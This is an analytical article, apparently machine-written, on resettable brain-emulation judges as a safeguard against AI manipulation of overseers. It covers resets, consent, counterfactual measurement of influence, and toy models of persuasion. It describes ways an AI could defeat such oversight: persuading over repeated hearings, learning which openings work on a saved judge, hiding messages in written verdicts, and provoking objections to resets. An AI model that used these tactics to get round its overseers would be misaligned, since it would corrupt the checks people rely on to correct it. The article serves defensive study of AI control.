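# Resettable emulated judges as a defense against AI manipulation

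## What a resettable judge is and where the idea came from

A resettable emulated judge is a proposed safeguard against manipulation by artificial intelligence (AI). The judge would be a brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and respond as that person would. It would hear an AI's answer, plan or argument and give a ruling. Its operators would then shut it down and start the next case from a copy saved before the hearing, so that the judge remembers nothing of the previous case. They could also start two judges from the same saved copy, let only one hear the AI, and see whether the rulings differ. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the case for and against the safeguard rests on argument, calculation, and experiments with people and language models (AI that produces text).

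People who oversee an AI more capable than themselves cannot check everything it proposes by redoing the work. At some point they have to read its explanation or ask it questions, and a successful explanation changes how they think. Flattery, selective evidence, false urgency and other forms of persuasion can change their thinking too, and if training has rewarded an AI for winning approval, it may have learned to use them. Overseers who have been manipulated this way would struggle to notice, because they would be relying on the same judgement that the AI has altered, and they would bring that altered judgement to the next case.

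Institutions have partial remedies for the manipulation of human judges, such as second opinions, rotation and sequestered juries. These replace or isolate a judge, but they cannot restore a judge to their state before the hearing.

### Saving, copying and resetting a mind

An emulation, like any running program, has a complete state at each moment: how active each simulated neuron is, how strong each connection is, and the level of each simulated chemical, so far as the model includes them. A computer can store all of this as a saved state. An operator can start any number of copies from it, each with the same memories, values, mood and half-finished thought. The copies diverge once they receive different inputs or the software draws different random numbers for them. A reset ends a running copy and starts again from the saved state.

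Resetting a judge is blunter than making someone forget an argument. It erases everything since the saved state, including useful learning and effects that no one noticed, such as a little more trust in the speaker or a phrase that stuck. Nobody has to find the memory of the argument or even know what the argument did. Only what left the session before the reset remains, which for a judge would be the verdict, a deliberately limited output. An exposure is one hearing of an AI's material by one copy, from the copy's start at the saved state to its verdict.

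A simulation of a fruit fly shows the process on a small scale, though its makers were studying something else. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, a running network built from a map of one fly's nervous system. In one version, the cells that carry the fly's code for smells stayed silent if the network started from silence. A weak signal from the smell receptors switched them on, and 67% of the cells kept firing after the researchers removed the signal. Starting the network from silence again is enough to clear this activity.

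A biological judge can't be reset. Someone would first have to record the whole state of a living brain, and even with a perfect record, there would be no way to return the brain to that state. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no one has recorded even 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best figure for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, is roughly half. Mapping individual connections between neurons requires cutting a dead brain into thin slices. Ordinary forgetting is a poor substitute for a reset, since people forget an argument but keep the opinion it gave them.

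A person can't be tested twice under the same conditions, because by the second run they have already ruled once and have had longer to think. Two different people differ before either hears the argument. Researchers get round this by assigning many people at random to hear an argument or not, which gives an average effect across the group but not the effect on one particular judge. Comparing two copies of a judge started from the same saved state, only one of which hears the argument, would show its effect on that judge, apart from any random variation the software adds.

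### From worker copies to judges

The idea began with emulated workers rather than judges. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers what a society with such workers would look like, and much of its answer depends on saved states. An employer could save a worker at a moment of peak alertness, start a copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. A trainer could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses and build the next generation from those that did best. This already compares copies that start from the same state, though for the purpose of training. An organisation could also test an emulation's loyalties exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting the software, and then rely on every later copy starting with the same loyalties.

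An emulation may not keep the values it starts with. Value drift is a change in what a mind cares about, brought on by experience or argument. Shulman proposed preventing it in emulated soldiers, police and bureaucrats by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a fresh one from the same saved state. Shulman saw that this method would serve a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well. The paper also has treaty inspectors regularly revert to saved states, though the purpose there is to make them forget what they saw so that they cannot pass a country's secrets to its enemies. Shulman wanted the inspectors' messages to be short and public as well, to leave no room for codes, a restriction that resembles limiting a judge to a narrow verdict. A later talk, *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (Shulman 2012), reversed the arrangement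 and had humans supervise emulations they did not trust.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson (2011) objected that using fresh copies gives up too much. He argued that copies that stay at work adapt to their different tasks, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. The same objection applies to judges, because a judge who begins every case from one saved state never gets better at judging and cannot remember that the same AI tried the same trick last week. The operators can train the judge further and save a new state, as Shulman allowed for workers, but the new state then includes some experience and they must test it again.

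In Stuart Armstrong's toy model, someone finds a scientist with Gandhi's ethics and Einstein's mind, emulates that person, and runs the emulation at enormous speed to bring the world to safety. The emulation is reset after every hour of its subjective time, and only text passes from one hour to the next, in a virtual book or library. Keeping each run short limits how much power and isolation can change the emulation's character. The library is the weak point because it grows, so each new copy spends more of its hour reading, and because a copy that had come to resent being reset could leave its successors a plan to stop the resets.

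A judge in the proper sense appears in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which examines whether an institution could keep its goals for millions of years once AI can do all human work. Written rules don't cover new kinds of cases, so the three suggested storing the goal as a mind, emulated or artificial, and starting that mind from scratch whenever a case is unclear. This prevents drift from earlier cases. They acknowledged that the judge can still drift during the present case, because it may have to learn a great deal before ruling, and two fair summaries of the same complicated facts may lead to different rulings. To address this, they suggested starting many copies, giving each a different summary with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and letting the copies discuss their conclusions.

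Shulman's and Armstrong's schemes both guard against drift, and neither the officials nor the scientist faced anyone trying to persuade them. *AGI and Lock-in* is closer to the manipulation problem because it covers the effect of the case material itself, but it attributes the trouble to a complicated world, not to an opponent who writes the summary to win. Drift takes time, so a short working life limits it, whereas a hostile speaker can plan for the time available. Random drift also varies from one mind to the next, and *AGI and Lock-in* proposes to cancel it by majority vote among many minds with slightly different backgrounds. Copies of one judge, however, share the same weaknesses, so an argument that exploits one of them will tend to persuade every copy.

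### Undoing, revealing, preventing

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that a reset undoes what an AI did to its judge, that comparing copies of the judge reveals it, and that one or the other prevents a wrong verdict. To see the difference, suppose an AI asks permission to replace the control software of a power grid and argues its case before an emulated judge. The judge would have refused based on the application alone, but approves after the hearing.

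Resetting the judge undoes the effect on the judge almost by definition, provided that nobody has tampered with the saved state and nothing except the verdict got out. But it doesn't retract the judge's approval, and engineers may already be installing the software.

To see the argument's effect, operators need a copy of the judge that did not hear it. If that copy refuses where the exposed copy approved, the argument made the difference (again leaving random variation aside). Any such change in the verdict is influence, whether good or bad, and measuring it by comparing exposed and unexposed copies is counterfactual comparison. The operators still do not know whether the AI deceived the judge or pointed out a dangerous fault in the old software. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that works other than by giving the judge good reasons, and philosophers dispute its exact boundary.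 Counterfactual comparison requires copying the judge but not resetting it, so operators could leave both copies running indefinitely and still get their result. They could also reset the judge after every case without comparing copies.

Preventing the wrong approval is harder. In a single-exposure attack, the AI's manipulation produces a wrong verdict within one hearing, so the reset comes too late. Comparing the two copies' answers helps only if the operators hold the verdict back until they have seen both answers and have a rule for what to do when they differ. Throwing out every verdict that the argument changed would stop the attack, but there would be little point in a hearing because the AI could never teach the judge anything.

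Resets block manipulation that takes several hearings to prepare. An AI might behave impeccably in twenty small cases to earn the judge's trust, then exploit that trust in the twenty-first. This fails against a judge who starts afresh each time. However, the AI may keep records from case to case and learn which openings work on this particular saved state, while the judge remembers nothing about the AI from earlier cases.

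### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Emulating a human in this sense is a long way off. When they wrote, the largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show single connections was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

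The largest wiring diagram of a whole brain is of a fruit fly's, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). It has 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Minnick and colleagues used a similar diagram to simulate a female fly. They gave its 172,433 neurons standard settings from an earlier model, did no training, and connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly found its way to 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, compared with 18% for a network with the connections shuffled, so the wiring accounts for a good deal of behaviour. But of 15 pathways with a known role in the animal, only seven passed every test, and several of the others seemed to depend on things the diagram omits, such as electrical connections between neurons and the brain's background activity.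 To get a realistic code for smells, the researchers had to reduce one class of connection to 15% of its nominal strength. A comparable error in a human emulation might produce something that talks fluently but is no longer the person everyone had agreed to trust.

Size is less of an obstacle than it was. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese supercomputer to simulate as many neurons (86 billion) and connections (100 trillion) as a human brain has. The team estimated the broad layout from brain scans and drew the strengths of individual connections at random from a distribution, so the network doesn't reproduce any particular person's brain. The strengths also never change, because the model leaves out plasticity, the process by which experience alters a brain. An argument could therefore have no lasting effect on such a network, but the network also couldn't learn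 the facts of a case. Speed may be another obstacle. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University, also with 86 billion neurons, ran at 1/120th of natural speed. For illustration, an hour-long hearing would take five days at that rate.

The newest large project, announced in November 2026, aims instead to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). A model that learns to predict scans of many brains would probably count as a simulation under the definition above, but it would not reproduce any one of those brains.

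In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons guesses that the first human emulation will arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Schons doubts that AI will shorten this very much, since the slow steps involve handling tissue. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from many people's data. This is awkward for emulated judges, because much of their appeal is that each would be a particular person whose record and character others can vouch for. A generic emulation would have no such record, so testing would be the only way for it to earn trust.

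### Language models as stand-ins

Language models are one kind of resettable judge that already exists. A model stores what it learned in training in a fixed set of numbers, its weights, and a hearing gives it new text without changing them. If an operator closes the session and opens another with the same weights and instructions, the model starts in exactly the same state as before, unless someone has retrained it or switched on a memory feature. Copies cost very little, so anyone with access to a model can compare thousands of exposed and unexposed copies. *AGI and Lock-in* prescribes the same routine for artificial minds as for emulated ones, and expects purpose-built AI of human ability to arrive before emulations.

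The main difference between the two kinds of judge is whose judgement they deliver. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which picks up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The written record tends to have similar gaps on hard cases, because these are often the ones nobody wrote about beforehand. A language model may rule well on them, but its ruling is not evidence of what a particular trusted person would have said.

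Exposure to an argument also leaves different traces in a language model and an emulation. For a language model, the trace is a transcript, which an operator can read, shorten or reorder before trying again. In an emulation with working plasticity, a hearing would alter connections all over the brain, and no one yet knows how to read an argument's effect from such changes. The two might also be fooled by different things. A language model may give way to an odd string of characters that a person would ignore, and it may share blind spots with the AI it is judging if the two learned from similar data. An emulation would have human blind spots, which people have been learning to exploit for thousands of years. Experiments with language models can therefore show whether the procedure of copying, comparing and resetting works as intended, but experiments on living people are closer evidence of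 how easily an emulated person would give way.

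## Preparing the judge: consent, the saved state and what survives a reset

Before the first hearing, the operators of an emulated judge must decide whose brain to emulate, when to save the emulation, how long each copy will run, and what may leave the session. They also need the consent of the person they emulate, because every hearing ends with the shutdown of a copy that thinks and remembers as that person does. These choices involve tradeoffs. For example, a longer session helps the judge with a hard case, but it also gives the AI more time to manipulate the judge, and the reset erases more of the copy's experience.

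### Whom to emulate and when to save

There is little published advice on choosing whom to emulate. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person uploaded be of a suitable age and have no brain injury or mental disorder. A judge would also need a record of sound decisions, enough knowledge to follow the cases, and a settled willingness to be reset. Shulman expected the best candidates for emulated work in general to combine productivity with suitable values and views about personal identity. But screening for those views could skew the choice of judges, because people who wouldn't mind their own deletion may be unusual in other ways, which could affect how they rule on a plan that puts lives at risk.

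If the first emulations are generic, as Schons expects, nobody can consent in advance on the judge's behalf. Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine such a case in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. Their emulation, Emma, starts as an average of brain scans from thousands of volunteers and goes through the equivalent of millions of years of disordered processing before she can think coherently. Because Emma is not any of the volunteers, their agreement to be scanned does not count as her consent.

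Every copy inherits the judge's state at the moment of saving, so the timing matters. A judge should be alert when saved, like Shulman's workers, but one saved in an irritable mood will be irritable at every hearing. One person who replied to Armstrong's toy model and was willing to be the emulated scientist wanted some short trial runs first and a good mood at the main saving point. Emma's makers find that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. A judge saved with such a false belief would begin each hearing already deceived, which is a bad condition for someone who has to notice deception. It would be better to tell the judge plainly what is about to happen, ask for agreement, and save straight afterwards, so that every copy starts with a fresh memory of having agreed.

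Operators could also brief a judge and save it again before letting the AI speak, as Shulman suggested for workers with longer jobs. Every reset would then return the judge to the briefed state. But those resets can't remove the briefing's own influence, so the AI should have no part in writing the briefing.

The operators should also keep the state from before the briefing. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative principles, suggests letting an earlier saved state of a mind observe the effects of a later change and approve or veto it. Here, an unbriefed copy could question a briefed one and decide whether it still trusts that copy's judgement. This check is limited because the unbriefed copy may have to hear the same misleading material to understand the answers. *AGI and Lock-in* raises this problem for testers in general, and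 suggests resetting both the tester and the tested if even a few testers suspect that something has gone wrong.

### How long a copy should run

Armstrong's emulated scientist had one subjective hour between resets. In the replies, a defender of the scheme argued that the values of a stable, thoughtful person are unlikely to change much in an hour, given stable surroundings and moderate stimulation. Others worried that an hour was too short to pass on useful work, and one proposed a subjective week so that the scientist could write down everything important. A judge is in a harder position than the scientist, because the AI may spend the hour trying to change the judge's mind.

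*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements. The shifts persisted for 14 days, whereas earlier research cited in the paper found that conformity to other people's opinions typically fades within about three. A judge who was never reset could therefore carry the effect of one brief hearing through two weeks of other cases.

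Short sessions also limit how much a judge can work out. Between September and November 2018, the research organisation Ought had 103 volunteer programmers tackle mathematical programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for someone who had seen none of the previous work. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. They estimate that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The comparison was not rigorous, because the players had little practice at relay and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

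The longest chain had 41 players and made substantial progress, but a one-line bug survived to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes in such a large program. A false premise that an AI slipped into a judge's notes could survive in the same way, because each copy would have too little time to recheck the notes it inherited. Copies of one person would probably read each other's notes faster than strangers do, but they might also overlook the same mistakes.

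One participant remembered opening a ten-page document and, in a few cases, spending the whole turn reading. Players made progress more easily when an earlier player had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the problem. Goldhaber and Evans also cite a study in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Trying to explain why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps by discouraging experiment. A judge's notes may therefore be safer if they list facts and open questions without interpreting them. But the copy writing the notes still has to choose which facts to include, and the AI it has just spent an hour with may have influenced that choice.

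*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that emulations can't act competently in the world if they are constantly reset. For long research projects, it suggests that one copy study the subject at length while other copies, which spend much less time on it, approve or reject each new insight or design. A court could work the same way, with a long-running copy learning the case and fresh copies ruling on its conclusions. The fresh copies would see less of the AI's material, but would depend on the long-running copy to tell them what was in it.

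Shorter sessions do let operators test the saved state on the kind of input it will meet. They could look for a workable length by testing copies of the judge on cases with known answers and neutral material, lengthening the session until the rulings stop improving. Cases that need more time would have to go to the judge in parts or to a different kind of oversight.

### How much influence resets prevent

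A toy model with invented numbers shows what resets buy. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 1% to the false claim that a certain AI needs no supervision. The odds on the claim are 1 to 99. Suppose also that each session with the AI raises the judge's log-odds, the natural logarithm of those odds, by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.1, or about 1.105, so after *n* sessions without resets:

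odds = (1/99) × e^(0.1*n*)

One session raises the judge's belief in the claim from 1% to about 1.1%, a change hardly anyone would notice in themselves. The belief reaches 11% after 25 sessions and passes 50% at the 46th. Fifty sessions multiply the original odds by about 148, which brings the belief to about 60%. If the operators reset the judge after each session, every copy starts at 1% and none passes about 1.1%.

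Some of the influence returns when a new copy reads its predecessor's notes. Suppose each new copy takes on a fixed share of its predecessor's total shift this way, and the session then adds another 0.1.

| Share of the shift passed on in notes | Belief after 50 sessions |
|---|---|
| None (full reset) | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 98% | 20% |
| 100% (no reset) | 60% |

On these assumptions, a leak does little damage unless it is almost complete, because each handover loses part of the influence the AI had gained. Notes can also convey more confidence than the argument produced. A copy that is still very doubtful might write that the safety case "looks sound so far", and its successor, trusting its own style and judgement, might treat the safety case as settled.

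Real persuasion is less regular than the model. *Talk2AI* (2026) introduces a dataset of persuasive AI conversations with 770 Italian adults over four waves. It cites earlier evidence that repeated conversations probably change people's certainty and their view of the speaker to varying degrees. Some judges might stop moving after the second session, or turn against an AI that keeps pressing the same point. Language models are a closer analogue of a judge without resets. In one test in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one model spends ten rounds trying to change another's initial belief, using techniques such as appeals to values or empathy. The earlier rounds stay in the conversation, and beliefs change as they accumulate.

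The model also leaves out whether the judge should have changed its mind. If each of the fifty sessions had contained a small piece of sound evidence, 60% might be the right belief, and a judge reset after every session would never reach it. Good evidence can add up only if someone presents it within a single session, where bad arguments can add up too.

### What a reset leaves in place

Resetting the judge does not erase the verdict, any written notes, the memories of operators who have read the transcript, or the AI's record of what worked. Each of these can influence a later case. The operators can control all of them to some extent, but doing so has drawbacks.

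The verdict is the easiest to narrow. If it can only be "approve" or "refuse", it carries at most one bit of information. If the writer of a 500-word report could choose each word freely from about 1,000, the report would carry about ten bits per word, or 5,000 in all. Grammar and sense remove much of that freedom, but even a tenth of that figure would equal 500 one-bit verdicts. A report therefore has room for an argument, a plan, or a hidden message to the next copy, which a single bit does not. A wrong approval can still do great harm on its own.

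*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes how two emulations could settle a dispute about secrets by putting short-lived copies of themselves into a "safe" that outputs only one bit. From that bit, one emulation can learn that it would agree with the other if it knew what the other knows. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar arrangement for searching private computers, in which a digital inspector reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memories. Both arrangements are meant to keep private information from getting out, but neither protects the copy inside from a persuasive companion. A bit from Hanson's safe could therefore mean either that one copy informed the other or that it fooled it.

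A one-bit verdict also gives no reasons, which makes it hard to appeal or learn from. Two bits would allow four answers: approve, refuse, ask for more information, or withdraw from the case. Operators would have to release every answer at a fixed time, because a judge who could choose when to finish could use the delay to send extra information.

Operators who want to know more will be tempted to read the transcript. This exposes them to the AI's argument, and unlike the judge, they cannot be reset. They may then choose the next case, write the next briefing or decide whether the judge is still reliable. They could instead keep the transcript sealed and have a fresh copy of the judge, or an emulation of somebody else, read it and answer fixed questions before being reset. An outside auditor should still be able to examine the transcript, perhaps after the decision and with no further role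 in that AI's cases.

The AI's memory can undo much of what the judge's resets achieve. In the toy model, suppose the AI learns from each hearing and can shift each fresh copy by 0.1 more than the last. It shifts the first copy by 0.1 and the fiftieth by 5.0, enough to take a judge who has never met the AI from 1% to 60% in one session. The operators should therefore reset the AI as well, keep earlier transcripts and verdicts away from it, and make sure nobody uses them to train its successors. They should also guard the saved state, because whoever holds it can probe it repeatedly and, as Bostrom and Shulman warn, perfect an attack that works on every copy.

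Resetting the AI also prevents it from learning from an honest misunderstanding and explaining itself better next time. A reset doesn't remove what the AI knew at its starting point. If its training included the judge's books, speeches and past rulings, it will be well prepared for every first meeting.

### Consent to being reset

The procedure should be run only with the judge's consent. Bostrom and Shulman propose that an AI capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it, and the case is at least as strong for an emulated person. Consent also matters for a practical reason: a judge who sees the coming reset as an execution has a motive to prevent it, and an AI could offer help in exchange for a favourable verdict.

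Shulman, drawing on earlier work by Hanson, noted that if psychological similarity is what matters, deleting an emulation and starting a copy from the night before may be no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of partying. He also cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman acknowledged that a reset differs, because the new person in the teletransporter continues from the old one's last moment, whereas a reset judge is replaced by a copy made before the hearing. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember, and not as death. But he is forecasting the views of minds that a competitive economy has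 selected for their usefulness, so his forecast is weak evidence that those views would be right.

A related view is that identity depends mainly on memories. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, cites an argument that creating and deleting branches of a person may sometimes be permissible as long as the memories persist. This offers a reset judge only partial reassurance, because it keeps its memories up to the saved state but loses those of the hearing. The loss grows with the length of the session. Losing an hour might seem trivial, but after a year of study a copy could have formed friendships and convictions that the saved state lacks. This is a moral reason to keep sessions short, in addition to the risk of drift.

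Others think that a reset kills someone. Several people said so in reply to Armstrong, and one of them would accept it only because everyone else's life was at stake. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but in their story Emma's makers delete whole copies and leave nothing of the person. They also reject the defence that the makers are protecting humanity. Emma poses no immediate threat, so they compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists for what they might one day do, and the makers created whatever danger there is. The defence looks even weaker for a judge, because a copy that the AI has manipulated is a victim, and the operators arranged its meeting with the AI.

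It is uncertain whether an emulated judge could be harmed. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that an emulation might not be conscious if consciousness depends on more than the functions a brain carries out. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Bradley and Saad suggest that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma has moral interests comparable to a human's below 1%. Even a small chance matters when there are many copies. If a court used 1,000 copies on one case, and resetting each had a 1% chance of killing a person, the expected number of deaths would be ten.

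Operators could store each copy's final state instead of deleting it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this for advanced AI systems, suggest a storage budget of perhaps 0.1% of running costs, and hope that a safer society could later revive and compensate the stored minds. Operators could still reset the judge, because the next case would start from the original saved state. But they would accumulate an archive of minds that an AI may have manipulated. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem, because someone has to decide when to make them and ensure that nobody eventually destroys them.

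Shulman's appeal to willing volunteers applies whether or not a reset is a death. A soldier ready to die for her country might be ready to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. On this account, a judge could believe that each reset is a death and still accept it to help keep AI under control. Such people exist, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that relying on them is dangerous, because if there is demand for compliant minds, one unusually compliant person could be copied into an enormous exploited underclass. A judge who agrees to ten hearings should not be treated as having agreed to ten million.

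Bradley and Saad raise four difficulties for consent. Shaping an emulation begins before the emulation can agree to it. Consent should be informed, yet Emma's makers constantly deceive her to test her. They argue that a severe harm mainly for other people's benefit requires stronger evidence of consent, as when someone donates a kidney to a stranger. Finally, agreement at one time does not guarantee agreement later, especially in a mind that is changing.

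A faithful emulation of a known volunteer would fare better than Emma on the first two. The volunteer can agree before the scan, after learning how the hearings and resets will work. *Replication Ethics* argues, however, that even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as the original, in which case the volunteer's consent can't bind it. The operators should ask again once the emulation is running, though by then they will have created it without its consent. They may also need to test it with staged cases that it believes are real. Hanson's emulations agree in advance to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality, and a judge could give the same kind of general permission. That consent would not be fully informed, but the judge would be deceived far less than Emma is.

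The volunteer also risks having their mind run on a system controlled by someone who may not have their best interests at heart. The biostasis survey mentions this fear and notes that it is more worrying for people who believe the emulation would really be them. Payment can't easily make up for this risk. Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one person does not repair a wrong to another, so if each copy is a separate person, a fee to the volunteer's family does nothing for the copy that sat through the hearing.

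### When a copy changes its mind

A copy might agree at the saved state and object forty minutes into a hearing. *Uploading Brain into Computer* raises the question of whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that no longer sees the value of its project and stops work. With a judge, the AI may also have produced the objection, since persuading a manipulated judge to refuse its reset would be an effective way to keep that judge in place.

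There is some reason to let the earlier agreement stand, since the saved state has not heard the AI. The judge may also have agreed precisely because it expected that a later copy might lose its nerve or be persuaded to back out. Bostrom and Shulman's safeguard, in which an earlier state can veto later changes to a mind, also supports keeping the agreement. But the earlier state isn't the one about to end, and it can't know what the hearing will be like. Research volunteers can ordinarily leave a study even after signing a consent form. Holding a copy to the agreement whatever it says would be unlike most forms of consent that people respect, and Bradley and Saad's point about changing minds applies fully here.

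One possible solution is to remove an objecting copy as judge without deleting it. The operators would discard its verdict and start again from the saved state. They could pause the objector and store its state, or let it keep living in a closed environment with no contact with the AI or the court. Hanson expects retirement at a slow running speed to be very cheap, so the operators might be able to afford it for a few objectors. But an AI that found a reliable way to provoke objections could make the arrangement expensive and halt the court, and some copies would regard indefinite confinement as no better than deletion.

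Resets also hide objections from the next copy. Even if 300 copies have asked not to be reset, copy 301 will wake as willing as the first, and its consent is hardly informed unless someone tells it about the objections. The operators could tell it how many earlier hearings and objections there have been, without the objectors' reasons, then ask again and save a new state if it agrees. Even these numbers would carry a little influence across the reset, and an AI able to provoke objections could discourage the judge from serving by raising the count.

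## Measuring what an exposure did to the judge

Suppose a judge hears an AI argue for installing new control software on a power grid, then approves the plan. To find out whether the argument changed the ruling, the operators need to know how the same judge would have ruled without hearing it.

### The fundamental problem of causal inference

With a human judge, nobody can observe this. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote Y(u, t) for the outcome that a person u would have after a treatment t, and Y(u, c) for the outcome the same person would have under some alternative c. The effect of the treatment on that person is then

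effect on u = Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

We can observe only one of the two terms. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody will find out how she would have scored after a year of the old one. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

One workaround is to question people before and after the exposure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, showed them an AI debate about it, and asked again. They used the first answer as a stand-in for what the person would have said at the end without the debate. That works only if the answer doesn't depend on when the question is asked, and if being asked once doesn't affect the later answer. Holland points out that both assumptions are reasonable for a light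 switch, but they are much less reasonable for a person, who may stick to a first answer to stay consistent.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals before and after a chat with a language model. Among those who discussed the proposals, opinions were more spread out afterwards, and the change was statistically significant. But a control group chatted about travel instead, and the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.07). Without the control group, the researchers might have attributed the change to the policy discussions when it could have had some other cause.

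The other common design assigns people at random to different groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measures persuasion as the difference in average opinion between people whom a language model tried to persuade and people who had no such conversation. Nobody has to answer twice, but if an argument makes half of the people more favourable and the other half less favourable by the same amount, the average effect is zero. Holland warns that when people react very differently, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, and a court with a single judge needs to know the effect on that judge. The groups also have to be large. One experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which compared AI with professional charity fundraisers, used 2,888 people.

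Saved states remove the problem. Neal observes in *The Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference* that it doesn't arise inside a computer program, because the experimenter can run the program, change the treatment and run it again from the same state. Holland describes another solution, which is to find two units so alike that they would respond identically. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully for this reason, but samples that look the same may still differ. Two copies of an emulation start from the same file, and the operators can check that they match bit for bit.

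*Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, on the blog Cold Takes, suggested that digital people could discover their own biases by having copies of themselves hear the same arguments delivered differently, or by speakers of a different apparent race or gender, and checking whether the copies reached different conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* is closer to AI supervision. It lists, as one sign that a system may be going wrong, that the system endorses options that less-informed versions of itself strongly reject. Operators could turn these suggestions into a measurement by using control groups, as persuasion researchers already do.

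### Influence as a difference between distributions

Because of random variation between copies, one approval from an exposed copy and one refusal from an unexposed copy prove little. The operators have to run many copies of each kind and compare how often they approve. For a judge saved in state s and an AI's material m,

influence of m = P(approve | s, m) − P(approve | s, no material)

Here P is the proportion of copies that would approve if the operators ran an unlimited number of them. The formula gives the size and direction of the change in the verdict, but not whether manipulation caused the change.

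If the judge has more than two possible verdicts, the approval rate can hide a change. Suppose unexposed copies approve 20% of the time, refuse 50%, ask for more information 25% and withdraw 5%, while exposed copies approve 20%, refuse 70%, ask for more information 5% and withdraw 5%. Approval hasn't moved, but the judge has almost stopped asking questions. A standard way to capture this is to add up the absolute differences over all verdicts v and halve the total:

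influence of m = ½ × Σ |P(v | s, m) − P(v | s, no material)|

In this example the result is 20 percentage points. Two finite samples almost always differ a little by chance, so the operators would have to compare this result with the difference between two groups of unexposed copies.

### A protocol with three arms

Each group of copies that receives the same treatment is an arm of the experiment. A basic version would go as follows.

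1. The operators write down the question, the permitted verdicts, the number of copies and the size of difference that will count as evidence. They do this before any copy hears the AI.
2. They start the unexposed arm from the saved state, give each copy a short case file that the AI had no part in writing, and ask for a verdict.
3. They start the neutral arm from the same state. Its copies get the same case file, then unrelated material as long as the AI's, then the question.
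4. They start the exposed arm, whose copies get the case file, then the AI's material, then the question.
5. Software records each copy's verdict and its confidence from 0 to 100. The operators reset every copy.

The neutral arm controls for effects of an hour-long hearing other than those of the argument. The judge gets tired, has an hour to think about the case, and may change its mind merely because someone has asked about it. Hewitt and colleagues similarly needed their travel chats because half of their topics concerned chatbots, so talking to one about anything could have taught people something relevant. Holland's formula defines every effect relative to a stated alternative, which here can be no hearing or a hearing about something else.

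Suppose that 20% of unexposed copies approve the grid software, compared with 26% of neutral copies and 35% of exposed copies. The full hearing raised approval by 15 points, of which six came from sitting through an hour of talk and nine from what the AI said. The neutral material should come from someone other than the AI and be about as demanding as the AI's. During a dull travelogue, the judge might think about the power grid, which it would be too busy to do while following a difficult argument.

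Asking exposed copies whether the AI swayed them could miss influence they didn't notice, but comparing verdicts doesn't depend on their noticing it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, people rated a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as about equally convincing, although only the persuasive one changed their moral judgements.

Confidence ratings can reveal an influence too weak to change many verdicts. If a judge still refuses but its average confidence has dropped from 90 to 60, a second argument might persuade it to agree. Since a rating from 0 to 100 can carry more than six bits, the software could limit how much information leaks out by adding up the answers inside the closed system and releasing only the totals for each arm.

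### How many copies it takes

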